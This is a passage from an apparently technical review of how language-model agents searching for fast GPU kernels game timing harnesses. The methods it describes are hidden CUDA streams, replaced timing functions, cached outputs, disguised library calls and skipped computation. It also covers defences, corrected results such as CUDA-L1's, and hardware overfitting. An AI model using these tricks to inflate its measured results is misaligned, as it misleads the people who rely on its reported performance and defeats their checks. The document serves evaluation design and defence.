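CUDA events do not measure work on streams that are not tied to them. If a candidate launches its kernels on such a stream, the timed stream is empty and reaches the end marker almost at once. The output can still be correct, because the other stream may finish before the harness compares the results. *SOL-ExecBench* reports this exploit from kernel-writing agents, along with versions that move the work to background threads.

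In one version, a candidate launched its kernel on a different stream from the one PyTorch uses to record a CUDA graph. The kernel ran once during recording and filled the output with correct numbers, but it wasn't recorded in the graph, so every timed replay did nothing. A programmer who forgot to pass the stream to the kernel launch could get the same false time by accident.

Other agents returned an object that looked like an array but calculated its contents only when the harness compared it with the reference, after the clock had stopped. *SOL-ExecBench* now accepts only ordinary PyTorch arrays, waits for hidden GPU work to finish and counts the active threads. It also bans additional streams, which may leave a candidate unable to reproduce a baseline built with torch.compile.

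A candidate can also replace the function that reports elapsed time, because Python lets a program replace a library function for all the code in the same process. Some agents did this. *SOL-ExecBench* compares the memory addresses of its timing functions before and after each run to detect a replacement. *CANN Bench* (2026), a test of kernels for Ascend AI chips, protects its timing and profiling functions while it installs and runs a candidate, and rejects the run if they are no longer reliable.

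### Stored results

A timing loop calls the same function many times, so a candidate can save time by storing the answer and reusing it. Some candidates in *SOL-ExecBench* did the calculation once, during the correctness test, and copied the saved output on every timed call. They detected repeated calls by the memory address of the input. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes a search in which stored outputs passed the correctness checks. The agents in that search could read the project's whole codebase.

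*SOL-ExecBench* copies the inputs before each run and shifts their address by 256 bytes, so a candidate can't use the address to recognize an earlier call. The numbers in the inputs stay the same, however, so a candidate could recognize those instead. The benchmark relies on a language model that reads the code to find such cases. A harness could prevent this by drawing new numbers for every timed run and checking some of the timed outputs, but it would need a reference answer for each output it checks.

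Sakana AI's case, in which a result was left over in freed memory, needs a different fix because the candidate stored nothing. The harness can overwrite freed memory with an invalid value before the candidate runs, so that a program that writes nothing returns an obviously wrong output.

### Calls to existing libraries

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes six kinds of exploit that appeared during reinforcement learning. In most of them, the candidate only appears to compute its result with a new kernel. Some candidates call PyTorch's own routine and then run a custom kernel that copies the result unchanged or combines it with values that have no effect. Others run a custom kernel and ignore its output, or define one and never call it.

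A submission that calls a library instead of writing a kernel returns correct answers, and its measured times are real, so it is an exploit only if the task is to write a kernel. In training, however, rewarding library calls teaches the model to avoid writing kernels.

A profiler log lists the kernels that ran, and the harness can compare their names with those in known libraries. If it flags only programs with no custom kernel, a program can pass by adding a useless one. KernelAudit replaces a suspected library result with noise and checks whether the output changes, a test that is harder to evade.

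### Predictable inputs and unnecessary steps

Chun's folds depended on test inputs that never changed, and several of the QR kernels detected matrices from a known generator. Hari and colleagues found kernels that replaced a complicated function with a straight line or a constant, fitted to the benchmark's input shape. Stanford's updated KernelBench can draw inputs from a mixture of distributions, including skewed and heavy-tailed ones, but still uses the normal distribution by default.

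No correctness test can reject a kernel that skips an unnecessary step, as KernelBench's trivial tasks showed. One of these tasks multiplies two matrices, takes the maximum of each row, subtracts the row's mean and applies the GELU function. Only one number per row remains after the maximum, so subtracting the mean gives zero, and GELU of zero is zero. Models skipped the multiplication and wrote zeros so often that Hari and colleagues dropped the task, though they concede that the shortcut could be called a valid optimization.

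*SOL-ExecBench* ran a kernel-writing agent on every proposed problem before its release and removed those where the agent gained speed by exploiting an ambiguity. This finds many loopholes early, but a stronger agent may find others later.

### CUDA-L1's corrected speedups

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a language model by reinforcement learning, with speedup on an A100 GPU as the reward. They first reported an average speedup of 17.7x over KernelBench's 250 reference programs. They later found that some of the model's programs ran work on extra CUDA streams, which the timer did not measure. The current version of the paper reports that 82 of the 250 programs did this and gives much lower speedups.

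| | First reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, A100 | 17.7x | 3.12x |
| Median, A100 | 1.81x | 1.42x |
| Maximum, A100 | 449x | 120x |
| Mean, H100 | 17.8x | 2.39x |
| Median, H100 | 1.71x | 1.32x |

The mean on the A100 fell by more than four fifths, but the median fell by only about a fifth. One revision of the paper gives the corrected figures in the abstract and the old ones in the results tables, so anyone citing it should check which set they are using.

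In the old tables, the mean speedup was 50.8x for complete networks, compared with 12.3x for single operations and 6.39x for short sequences. This was a warning sign, because CUDA Agent and Kernel-Smith, which also trained models on KernelBench, had their smallest average gains on complete networks.

Li, Sun and colleagues took unusual care with their timing. They gave each candidate a GPU to itself for 30 minutes, randomized whether the candidate or the reference ran first, and discarded results that varied too much. If a speedup exceeded 3x or was more than twice the previous best, they repeated the measurement on a second A100 and accepted the speedup only if the two results agreed within 10%. They also checked the output on 1,000 random inputs instead of KernelBench's five.

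None of these checks could catch a program that ran its work on a CUDA stream the timer didn't measure. A program that escapes the timer on one A100 also escapes it on another, so comparing times across GPUs doesn't reveal the error. Testing on extra inputs didn't help because the program's outputs were correct.

The model also learned to write code that did less work than the reference, by storing results and by reducing a task's batch size or dimensions. Li, Sun and colleagues added rules against both to the prompt. The harness could prevent the second exploit more reliably by taking the sizes from its own copy of the task.

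Even the corrected mean includes a 64x speedup on the flawed diagonal-matrix task.

### The speed-of-light bound

A harness can reject some false times without knowing how the candidate produced them, by comparing them with the speed-of-light bound. The bound is the longer of two minimum times, one for the task's arithmetic and one for its memory traffic:

$$t_{\mathrm{SOL}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak arithmetic rate}}, \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{peak memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

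Stanford calculates the minimum running time for multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in BF16 on an H100. The multiplication takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. At the H100's peak of about 990 trillion operations per second, that takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices once and writing the result once moves about 100 million bytes, which takes about 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The arithmetic takes longer, so it sets the minimum, and a reading of 0.05 milliseconds must be false.

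Many exploits stay above the hardware's lower bound on running time because the bound assumes perfect use of the hardware, which real kernels rarely achieve. If an honest kernel takes 0.20 milliseconds and a candidate moves a quarter of that work outside the timed interval, the harness measures 0.15 milliseconds. That time is still physically possible, and the false speedup of 1.33x is large enough to win most searches.

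A slow baseline leaves even more room for a false speedup. Across the 59 KernelBench tasks that Hari and colleagues studied, a kernel running at the bound would be 7.46 times as fast as PyTorch, by the geometric mean. A check against the bound would therefore miss a false speedup of 5x on a typical task.

The number format also affects which times are flagged. Hari and colleagues calculated the bound for 16-bit arithmetic, since their agents could use it, and flagged a time only if it was more than 10% below the bound. 32-bit arithmetic is slower, so the measured time of a kernel that uses it has to fall further before it is flagged.

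A legitimate kernel can also run in less time than the bound. *SOL-ExecBench* calculates its bounds from the shapes of the arrays alone, so it cannot allow for savings that depend on their values, such as those from repeated data. It therefore treats a time below the bound as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the bound.

The benchmark also uses the bound in its score. With *T*_b as the baseline's time and *T*_k as the candidate's, the score is

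$$S = \frac{T_b - t_{\mathrm{SOL}}}{(T_k - t_{\mathrm{SOL}}) + (T_b - t_{\mathrm{SOL}})}$$

The score equals 0.5 at the baseline's speed and 1 at the bound. This prevents one false reading from dominating an average, as extreme speedups did in the first CUDA-L1 results, but an exploit can still outscore a legitimate kernel. With a baseline of 0.20 milliseconds on the matrix task, a legitimate kernel at 0.18 milliseconds scores 0.60, while the false reading of 0.15 milliseconds scores 0.84.

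### NVIDIA's integrity study

In March 2026, Hari and colleagues at NVIDIA published the most detailed count of exploits. They reviewed the searches in which GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 made 40 attempts at each of the 59 tasks. Each model worked in a plain loop, with the compact kernel language, with structured guidance, or with both. Under structured guidance, the model measures its best kernel, compares it with the speed-of-light bound, ranks several ideas for closing the gap and tries the most promising. A controlling program can run these steps one by one, or the prompt can describe them.

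Three detectors checked the programs after the searches had finished. One flagged times below the speed-of-light bound, and another flagged programs in which the profiler found only library kernels. The third was a language model that read each candidate alongside the reference program and a description of the required work. It gave each candidate one of three labels: no issues, minor issues, or gaming, meaning that the program skipped the intended computation. Minor issues, such as a small approximation or an assumption about memory layout, were accepted because they barely affected the speed.

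Without the filters, GPT-5.2 with the compact language would have had a geometric mean speedup of 5.34x instead of 2.85x. GPT-5-mini with the same language would have reached 2.28x instead of 1.27x if library calls had counted. The speed-of-light detector fired least often because most gaming attempts were too slow to cross the bound.

The paper reports 306 exclusions for GPT-5.2 with the compact language and 113 for GPT-5-mini in the plain loop, and concludes that more capable models game more. But the two searches also differed in their tools, and the paper's counts for GPT-5-mini show that the tools affect the number of exclusions.

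| GPT-5-mini search | Library calls only | Gaming | Library calls, with rules in the prompt | Gaming, with rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 113 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Compact language | 345 | 50 | 51 | 95 |
| Structured guidance | 15 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Both | 63 | 35 | 26 | 19 |

With the compact language, GPT-5-mini had 395 flags, 345 for library calls and 50 for gaming, which is more than GPT-5.2's 306. The 113 in the paper's comparison counts only library calls and omits the nine gaming attempts. The total of 395 also conflicts with the paper's statement that the detectors removed between 7 and 314 attempts per search. The counts therefore do not show that GPT-5.2 exploited the tests more often overall.

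Kernels that ignored their input and returned a constant or stored output accounted for 104 to 139 flags in each GPT-5.2 search but were rare with the weaker models. Hari and colleagues suggest that getting such a kernel to pass the test takes more sophisticated reasoning. Every model produced kernels that skipped steps.

The paper also reports far fewer exclusions, between 3 and 35, when a controlling program ran the structured guidance. Those numbers match the table's gaming counts for GPT-5-mini, and the totals including library calls are 18 and 98. In the original runs, guidance reduced both kinds of flag, especially library calls. Its effect on gaming is uncertain, however, because in the repeat runs with stricter prompts, gaming with guidance rose from 1 to 11 without the compact language and fell from 95 to 19 with it. The range also leaves out GPT-5.2, which received its guidance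 through the prompt. Filtering still cut that model's speedup from 3.57x to 2.79x when it had both guidance and the compact language.

Hari and colleagues counted each flagged attempt separately, but later attempts on a task tended to inherit exploits from earlier ones, so one discovery could produce many flags. An exploit found on attempt 10 and kept through attempt 40 adds 31 flags, while the same exploit found on attempt 35 adds only 6. Inherited exploits were more common with the stronger models. Because the review took place after the search, the search could build on programs that were later flagged. A detector that ran during the search might have left far fewer flags to count.

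The stricter prompts told GPT-5-mini not to rely on library calls or game the test. Across the four searches, library-call flags fell from 536 to 95, but gaming flags rose from 97 to 126. Each search ran only once with each prompt, so the rise may be due to chance. The stricter prompts clearly discouraged library calls, but detection was still needed.

These counts depend on a language model's judgement, and the paper gives no error rate for it. Some labels are also deliberately strict. For example, the reviewer marked a kernel as gaming if it reinterpreted a matrix as transposed without moving the data, though Hari and colleagues note that some applications would accept that.

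### Separate processes

*SOL-ExecBench* compiles and runs each candidate in its own process, with a 300-second limit, so a crash or a modified library cannot affect the next candidate. A candidate could still alter its own measurement if the timing code runs in the same process, so the benchmark also checks its timing functions for changes.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) keeps the timer and the accuracy test in processes that the kernel cannot reach, so a kernel that replaces a timing function in its own process does not change its measured time. It also evaluates the kernel inside a complete AI framework, which makes work on a hidden stream harder to conceal if the framework needs the result before it can continue.

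Timing from another process is less precise because the clock also measures launch overhead and the messages between the processes. This extra time hardly matters for a whole model, but it could obscure the difference between two kernels that each run for a few microseconds. The harness could time thousands of calls together to spread the overhead, but if those calls repeat the same input, the code can again run faster by storing the answer.

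### Code review by a language model

A reviewer that reads the code can recognize exploits nobody has listed in advance. In addition to the automatic checks, *SOL-ExecBench* has a language model inspect every submission before it runs. The benchmark flagged 14.5% of its agents' submissions for exploits.

As with a correctness test, a single missed exploit can determine the result of the search. If a reviewer catches 90% of exploits and a search produces five different ones, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Near-copies of one exploit give the reviewer more chances to catch it, but a reviewer that misses one copy is likely to miss the others for the same reason.

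Some submissions stored compiled machine code as text and loaded it when the program ran, so reading their source revealed nothing useful. A harness can block this only if it detects the loading step.

Human review takes more effort than automatic checks, so it suits the few programs that matter most. *SOL-ExecBench* requires human review before a candidate becomes a new scoring baseline. Stanford recommends carefully inspecting any high-scoring output even after all the automatic checks, and calls designing a robust reward an open problem. By contrast, the humans in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* set the rules and the test procedure but did not review the kernel code.

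### Independent re-timing

A second measurement helps if it does not share the first one's flaws. An outside user's script showed that the 150x speedup reported for a Sakana AI kernel was false. In the CUDA-L1 project, re-timing on a second GPU reproduced false results because it used the same timing method. A useful re-timing therefore runs in a new process, with different inputs and memory, and uses a different kind of clock. If the first harness used CUDA events on one stream, the second can use a host clock and wait for all GPU work to finish before reading it.

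Re-timing takes little compute because only the finalists need it, but it cannot catch a kernel that is fast because it skips work. A kernel that just writes zeros, or that omits a step without failing the correctness test, is fast however it is timed. Catching these kernels requires better tasks, better inputs or someone to read the code.

Hari and colleagues reviewed Sakana AI's archive this way but did not re-time the kernels. For each of 57 tasks, a language model read the kernels marked correct, starting with the fastest and stopping if it accepted one. It read 450 kernels and accepted one for each of 52 tasks. The accepted kernels had an average speedup of 1.13x by Sakana AI's own timings.

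### Whether a fixed scoring program contains a search

Most of these searches keep the scoring program fixed. One could argue that this makes them safe to leave unattended, because the scoring program can only accept or reject whatever code the language model proposes. A bad proposal would then waste some time but have no other effect, and the programs that survive would be correct and fast.

The argument assumes that a candidate can affect its score only by being a better solution. That is reasonable for a formal score, which the evaluator can check without running the candidate's code again, but not for a running time, because the timed code may run in the same process as the clock and be able to change it. Agents have done this by replacing the timing functions, and a scoring program is not really fixed if the candidate can change its clock.

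A candidate program can also affect more than its own score. The harness must run a program to check its answer, and the program may read or write files during that run. *SOL-ExecBench* tells its reviewing model to look for unauthorized file access before anything runs. A rejected program's error messages often go into later prompts, and an accepted exploit becomes the starting point for further attempts. In CUDA-L1, the score was also used to update the model's weights, so false times trained the model to write more programs like the ones that produced them.

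The best defence is to isolate the harness from the candidate, which can make the measured time reliable again. If the clock, test inputs, reference answers and final verdict all sit in a process that the candidate cannot reach, the candidate can return only an output, and an outside clock measures how long that took. Limits on file and network access can contain its other effects. *RealisticTritonBench* separates its timer and accuracy test from the candidate in this way, which prevents the candidate from replacing the timing functions.

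The evidence supports this reply for tampering, but most of the exploits in these studies did not involve tampering. The gaming Hari and colleagues found consisted of constant outputs, skipped steps, partial computations, reinterpreted matrices and functions fitted to the test, all of which would still work with a perfectly isolated clock. Isolation can guarantee that the reported time is the one the harness measured, but a good score reflects merit only if the task and the correctness test are also sound.

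A direct test of whether the clock's location affects the number of exploits would run the same search with the clock inside the candidate's process and again with it outside, and count the exploits among the winning programs. The 14.5% in *SOL-ExecBench* does not measure this effect, because it comes from one harness that already had many defences and counts only the exploits they caught.

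## Dependence of results on the hardware and input sizes used in the search

Even with an isolated clock and a sound correctness test, a measured running time is accurate only for one program on one machine with one set of inputs. A search that ranks candidates by that time adapts them to everything that affects the measurement, including properties of the machine that nobody intended the program to use.

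### Thompson's evolved circuit

In an extreme case from electronics, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search in 1996 to design a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with logic that software can rewire. The search loaded every candidate onto the same physical chip, played ten half-second tones, five at 1 kilohertz and five at 10 kilohertz, and scored the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two pitches (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*).

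The circuit could use only 100 logic cells in one corner of the chip, and it had no clock. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while one input cycle lasts about 100,000 times as long, so many people thought the task was impossible. With 50 circuits per generation and five seconds per test, the search took two to three weeks. From about generation 4,100, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

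Thompson then fixed the outputs of individual cells at constant values and found that only 32 cells affected how well the circuit worked. Some of these had no wired path to the output. He suggests that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. The search had used the chip's analog behaviour, which a simulation of ideal logic gates would have left out. The circuit worked less well on another part of the same chip and outside the range of temperatures in which it had evolved. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports the same weakness in other evolved circuits, whose frequencies changed with the temperature and the piece of silicon used.

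A GPU kernel is less exposed to this problem because the manufacturer specifies what each instruction must return. A kernel moved to another GPU that supports its instructions will usually still give the right answer, but it may no longer be the fastest version because the specification does not fix how long a whole program takes.

### Why the fastest program differs between machines

Tile size is a simple example. Suppose a kernel multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 32-bit numbers. Each processing unit loads one square tile from each matrix into its fast shared memory, multiplies them, and moves on to the next pair. Two tiles of width *T* take 8*T*² bytes, which is 32 kilobytes for a width of 64 and 128 kilobytes for a width of 128. Wider tiles reuse each number more often, so the kernel reads less from main memory. For matrices of width *n*, it reads

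$$\frac{8n^3}{T} \text{ bytes}$$

in total, or 8.6 billion bytes with tiles of width 64 and 4.3 billion with tiles of width 128. The table compares two invented chips.

| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory per processing unit | 64 KB | 160 KB |
| Arithmetic rate (operations per second) | 10 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth (bytes per second) | 1 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
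| Time for the arithmetic | 13.7 ms | 3.4 ms |
| Time for memory reads, width 64 | 8.6 ms | 5.7 ms |
| Time for memory reads, width 128 | Does not fit | 2.9 ms |
| Best width and running time | 64, 13.7 ms | 128, 3.4 ms |

If a chip overlaps arithmetic with memory reads, the running time is the longer of the arithmetic time and the memory-read time. A search on chip A would choose a width of 64, but that kernel would take 5.7 milliseconds on chip B, 1.7 times as long as the best version there. A search on chip B would choose a width of 128, which chip A cannot run.

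The best width also depends on the ratio of arithmetic rate to memory bandwidth. Chip A can do 10 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and chip B can do almost 27, so a kernel must reuse data more on chip B to keep the arithmetic units busy. Among real chips, the ratio is about 22 for Apple's M1 Pro and 43 for NVIDIA's RTX 4060, based on published figures for 32-bit arithmetic. A kernel that does 30 operations per byte can therefore reach the arithmetic limit on the Apple chip but is limited by memory bandwidth on the NVIDIA chip.

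The benefit of an optimization can also depend on how many processing units the GPU has. Hu and Zhou (2025), in *LLM-Powered Code Analysis and Optimization for Gaussian Splatting Kernels*, give an example from Gaussian splatting, which draws a 3D scene from many small, soft-edged blobs. The kernel divides a 778-by-519-pixel image into 1,617 blocks. An RTX 4060 has 24 processing units that each hold six blocks, so it runs 144 blocks at a time and needs 12 rounds. An A100 has 108 units and, at six blocks per unit, would need only three rounds, with the last half empty. Some blocks contain far more blobs than others. Units that finish early can take other blocks when there are 12 rounds, but with only three, a few slow blocks can delay the whole image. Dividing the work evenly is therefore more valuable on the A100.

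Special matrix instructions can change whether arithmetic or memory limits a kernel's speed. The original splatting kernel is limited by arithmetic. In a version called TC-GS, engineers rewrote part of it as matrix multiplication to run on NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, and the kernel became limited by memory instead. The rewrite would bring no such speedup on a chip without these units.

### Programs moved between chips

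DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) searched for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. In one experiment, its reward also included the running time measured on a particular chip, either an NVIDIA V100 GPU or Google's TPU v2. For 8,192 by 8,192 matrices, the resulting algorithms were about 8.5% faster than the standard routine on the V100 and about 10% faster on the TPU. On each chip, the algorithm found using the other chip gave a smaller speedup than the one found using that chip. These algorithms are more general than kernels because they specify only which blocks to add and multiply, but their speedups still depended on the hardware used in the search.

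Hu and Zhou's search for faster splatting kernels gives a more favourable result. They ran the search on an RTX 4060, then timed the best kernel on an RTX 2060 Super, an A4000 and an A5000, where it was still at least 30% faster than the original code. Much of the gain came from changes that should help on most NVIDIA GPUs, such as a quicker exponential function and fewer reads from main memory. However, all four GPUs are consumer or workstation cards, and Hu and Zhou expect different bottlenecks on large server GPUs such as the A100, which they did not test.

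Wiedemann and colleagues tested whether KernelFoundry adapts kernels to the hardware. They searched separately on two Intel GPUs, the Arc B580 graphics card and the Arc 140V, which is built into a processor. They then timed both sets of kernels on both GPUs for 20 Level 2 KernelBench tasks.

| | On the Arc 140V | On the Arc B580 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the GPU's own kernel was faster | 70% | 70% |
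| Average advantage of its own kernel | 1.54x | 1.11x |
| Geometric mean advantage | 1.30x | 1.04x |
| Own kernel more than 3% faster | 9 tasks | 11 tasks |
| Within 3% | 7 tasks | 6 tasks |
| Own kernel more than 3% slower | 4 tasks | 3 tasks |

The 70% figure overstates how much the kernels specialized. On 7 of the 20 tasks, the same kernel was more than 3% faster on both GPUs, so one search had found a better program. Each GPU ran its own kernel more than 3% faster than the other kernel on only 4 tasks. The study did not run the search twice on the same GPU, which would have shown how much two results differ by chance. One convolution task still shows a clear dependence on hardware. The two kernels were almost equally fast on the B580, but on the 140V the B580's kernel took five times as long as the other.

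Average speedup can also stay nearly the same across machines while individual kernels' speedups change substantially. When Wiedemann and colleagues retimed Sakana AI's Level 2 kernels on an A6000 instead of an H100, the average went from 1.59x to 1.61x, but one kernel's speedup fell from 1.91x to 0.95x and another's rose from 1.39x to 2.33x. On Level 1, the average fell from 1.42x to 1.01x. The timing method also changed, so the GPU may not account for all of these differences.

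### Searching again on each platform

If a kernel does not transfer well, the search can be rerun on the new chip. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works by having language models write Triton kernels for the same 110 PyTorch operations on six platforms: NVIDIA, the Chinese chip makers Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and two companies the paper does not name. The models wrote new code on each platform, so the results measure the kernel-writing systems rather than the portability of any one kernel.

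| Platform | Claude Code with Opus 4.6: correct | Speedup | AutoKernel with GLM-5.0: correct | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 92% | 0.86x | 87% | 1.00x |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80x | 56% | 1.01x |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87x | 64% | 0.99x |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83x | 25% | 1.01x |
| Platform A | 89% | 0.18x | 53% | 0.82x |
| Platform B | 96% | 0.89x | 59% | 1.00x |

Claude Code, a general coding agent, wrote correct kernels almost as often on the other platforms as on NVIDIA's, but AutoKernel, an agent built for writing kernels, did not. On Platform A, Claude Code's kernels were correct but ran at 0.18x the speed of the baseline, which is the platform's own implementation. A poor Triton compiler, a very good native library or badly chosen code could each explain that figure. The speedups cover only the operations that each system solved, so AutoKernel's 0.82x on Platform A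 comes from fewer operations than Claude Code's 0.18x. Most results come from a single run, and Zang and colleagues advise caution with differences below five percentage points.

Starting the search again also takes more tokens and time on less familiar hardware. Claude Code used 84 million tokens and 9 hours for the 110 operations on NVIDIA's platform. On the other five platforms, it used 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens and took 1.67 to 2 times as long.

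### Input sizes and contents

Changing the input size can have the same effect as changing the machine. One task in Gallego's benchmark is a three-dimensional Fourier transform that uses two buffers. It runs on an M1 Pro, whose last-level cache holds about 24 megabytes. For a cube with 32 points per side, the buffers take about half a megabyte and fit in the cache. At 128 points per side they take about 34 megabytes, so the kernel has to use main memory.

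Small inputs can also leave processing units idle. A 512-by-512 result has only 16 tiles if each tile is 128 by 128. If each unit computes one tile, 92 of an A100's 108 units are idle.

Gallego's searches scored each kernel on three input sizes and took the geometric mean. After each search, he tested the winner once on a fourth size that the search had not used. He ran all these tests on one chip, the M1 Pro, and leaves transfer between Apple chips to future work. The speedups below are relative to the starting kernel.

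| Task | Model | Sizes used in the search | Unseen size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.95x | 0.23x |
| Random sampling | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.6x | Wrong output |
| Random sampling | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.7x | 17.6x |
| Gravity between all pairs of bodies | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.83x | 1.24x |
| Fluid flow | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.46x | 0.97x |
| Plasma equilibrium | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.89x | 2.91x |

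The failed Fourier transform had special routines for 32, 64 and 128 points, the three sizes used in the search. For any other size it used a direct method whose work per output grows with *N* instead of log₂ *N*. At 256 points, that means 256 steps per output instead of 8, or 32 times as much arithmetic. The code was correct and fast at the sizes that determined its score, so the slow fallback did not lower the score.

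Claude's random sampler had routines for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and sent every other size to the 32-dimension routine. With 24 dimensions, it processed 32 values where only 24 existed and returned samples with the wrong statistics. Gemini's version kept a general routine for other sizes and worked correctly. GPT-5.5's version reached 18.6x at 24 dimensions, but it had a routine for exactly that size, so the result is weak evidence of its speed at 20 or 28.

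Testing a kernel at one unseen input size takes little compute but can still miss a fault. The test also stops being independent if the search runs again after each failure until a kernel passes. In robust-kbench's tests at new shapes, the losses were of the same kind but smaller.

The contents of the input matter even when its size stays the same. Hu and Zhou's search scored each kernel on one view of a room. The best kernel was 68% faster on that view but only 38% faster on average across other scenes. One edit shows how this can happen. The original code stops processing a pixel as soon as nearby blobs have made it opaque. A language model replaced this with a loop the compiler could unroll, copying the loop's body several times to reduce the number of checks. The new loop is faster if it runs for many steps, but it wastes work if the pixel is finished early. In the profiled workload,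 each thread processed 95% of its blobs on average, so stopping early saved little. In a scene where opaque objects hide most of what is behind them, the original loop could be faster.

### Software versions

Results also depend on the machine's driver, compiler and libraries, because a new version of any of them can change the running time of the candidate, the baseline or both. For example, unrolling the loop in the splatting kernel gave a gain of 5.66%. If a later compiler unrolled the original loop too, the baseline would become as fast as the candidate, even though neither program's source code had changed.

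Library updates often speed up a PyTorch baseline more than a hand-written kernel, because the baseline calls whatever version the user has installed, while the kernel contains its own code. Suppose a kernel has a speedup of 1.5x over the baseline. If an update cuts the baseline's time by 20% and the kernel's by 5%, the speedup falls to 1.5 × 0.80/0.95, or about 1.26x.

Software differences can also stop a program from running. Zang and colleagues found 288 records in the logs from Moore Threads' platform in which the system rejected code that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit integers. On Iluvatar CoreX, missing functions, language features or number formats affected at least 10 of the 110 operations, and the compiler sometimes hung or crashed. The next compiler release may fix such failures, so they aren't permanent limits of the chip.

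Retiming an old kernel on a new computer usually changes both the hardware and the software. For example, Wiedemann and colleagues used PyTorch 2.9, which was released after Sakana AI published its kernels. Separating the two effects would require timing the kernels on the new GPU with the old software, where it still runs, or on the old GPU with the new software.

### Overfitting or the purpose of the search

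Whether specialization is a fault depends on what is claimed about the kernel. If someone presents it as a faster Fourier transform but it is four times slower at the next size up, the search has overfitted. A user who installs it because of the 2.95x figure may lose time without noticing, since the output is still correct.

An organization that runs the same operation on the same chips all day searches in order to fit its code to them. Google's use of AlphaEvolve to choose tile sizes for its own training runs is an example. A kernel that must work well on every GPU may be slower on each one than a kernel tuned for that GPU. Hu and Zhou accept over-optimized code if it will only process similar inputs, but recommend feedback from more scenes if users need steady performance.

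Specialization is easier to justify when another search is cheap. Wiedemann and colleagues estimate model fees of $17.34 per kernel with GPT-5.4, which costs about three times as much as o3-mini. At that price, a company with five types of GPU could search separately on each for about $87 per kernel. But twenty kernels on five GPU types at ten input sizes would need 1,000 searches and about $17,000 in fees, plus GPU time and the work of checking and maintaining 1,000 programs. The search may also fail on an unfamiliar platform, as AutoKernel did on three quarters of the operations on Iluvatar CoreX.

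Some approaches fall between using one general kernel and using many specialized ones. For example, users can repeat KernelFoundry's tuning of block sizes on each machine without changing the main code. A program can also choose among a few kernels based on input size, if it has a good general routine for the other sizes.

The fitness score can also combine results from several machines or input sizes, but the choice of average then affects which kernel ranks highest. Suppose one kernel has speedups of 4x and 0.5x on two GPUs and another has 1.3x on both. The first has the higher geometric mean, at 1.41x, although it doubles the running time on the second GPU. This slowdown is harmless if the second GPU can keep its old code. If both GPUs must run the same program, the search should also reject any kernel that is slower than the old code on either one.

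### What a reported speedup must name

For other people to use a measured speedup, its report needs to name:

- the exact chip and its clock setting
- the versions of the driver, compiler and main libraries
- the input sizes, the kind of data and the number format
- the baseline, with its time on the same machine and software
- the machines and inputs that the search used, with separate results for any that it did not

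Reporting results for the hardware and input sizes used in the search separately from results for others shows whether a speedup holds beyond the search conditions. For example, GPT-5.5's Fourier transform was 2.95 times as fast as the starting kernel on cubes of 32, 64 and 128 points per side (geometric mean, M1 Pro, 32-bit arithmetic), but only 0.23 times as fast on cubes of 256 points per side. With both figures, someone who works with 256-point cubes can see that the starting kernel is the better choice.

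## Search over compiler passes and assembly code

A change to a compiler affects every program built with it, whereas a kernel only has to be fast at its own task. Some compiler searches still use running time as the score. Others use a proxy, such as the size of the compiled program, because timing a compiler change is slow and the gains are often small.

### What a search can change

LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, first translates source code into an intermediate form, a simple language that sits between the source code and the processor's instructions. Its passes rewrite this form, and a last stage turns it into machine code. A search can change:

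- which passes run, and in what order
- the numbers inside a pass, such as how many times to unroll a loop
- the rule by which a pass decides whether to act
- the code itself, in the intermediate form or in assembly, the readable version of machine code

The first three leave correctness to the compiler, because every pass is supposed to preserve what the program does. A search that edits the code directly loses that protection, so it needs a correctness test again.

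The order of compiler passes matters because each pass works on the code left by earlier passes. Inlining replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's body. Suppose a function multiplies two numbers and also writes a long log if its argument `debug` is true, and a program calls it with `debug` set to false. A clean-up pass that runs before inlining must keep the logging code, because another call might set `debug` to true. If inlining runs first, `debug` is always false in the copy, so the clean-up pass can reduce the copy to one multiplication.

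The opposite order, cleaning up before inlining, can also be better. If the inliner skips functions of more than 50 instructions, it will skip one with 60, even if 30 of them compute unused values. Cleaning up first shrinks the function to 30 instructions, which is within the limit. *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) explains that LLVM alternates the two steps, working from called functions up to their callers, so each clean-up affects later inlining decisions.

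LLVM 17 has more than 100 passes that transform code, which allows over 10²⁰ sequences of ten passes if passes can repeat. *Beyond the Phase Ordering Problem* (2024) tried every order for only 50 files, each containing a single function of at most 100 lines. Most developers use a preset sequence, such as `-O3` for speed or `-Oz` for small size.

### Why timing is harder here

Timing a new inlining rule requires rebuilding the compiler, using it to build a large program, and running that program on a realistic workload. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) needed about a week for 100 rounds of such a search. It avoided small benchmarks because large production programs spread their running time over many functions, and a small test covers few of them.

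The gains are also small. The best new rule in that study made the test program 0.61% faster. With 2% noise per run, a harness would need about 130 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small. Changing the compiler also moves code to new memory addresses, and Mytkowicz and colleagues found in their experiments that this alone changed running times by several percent.

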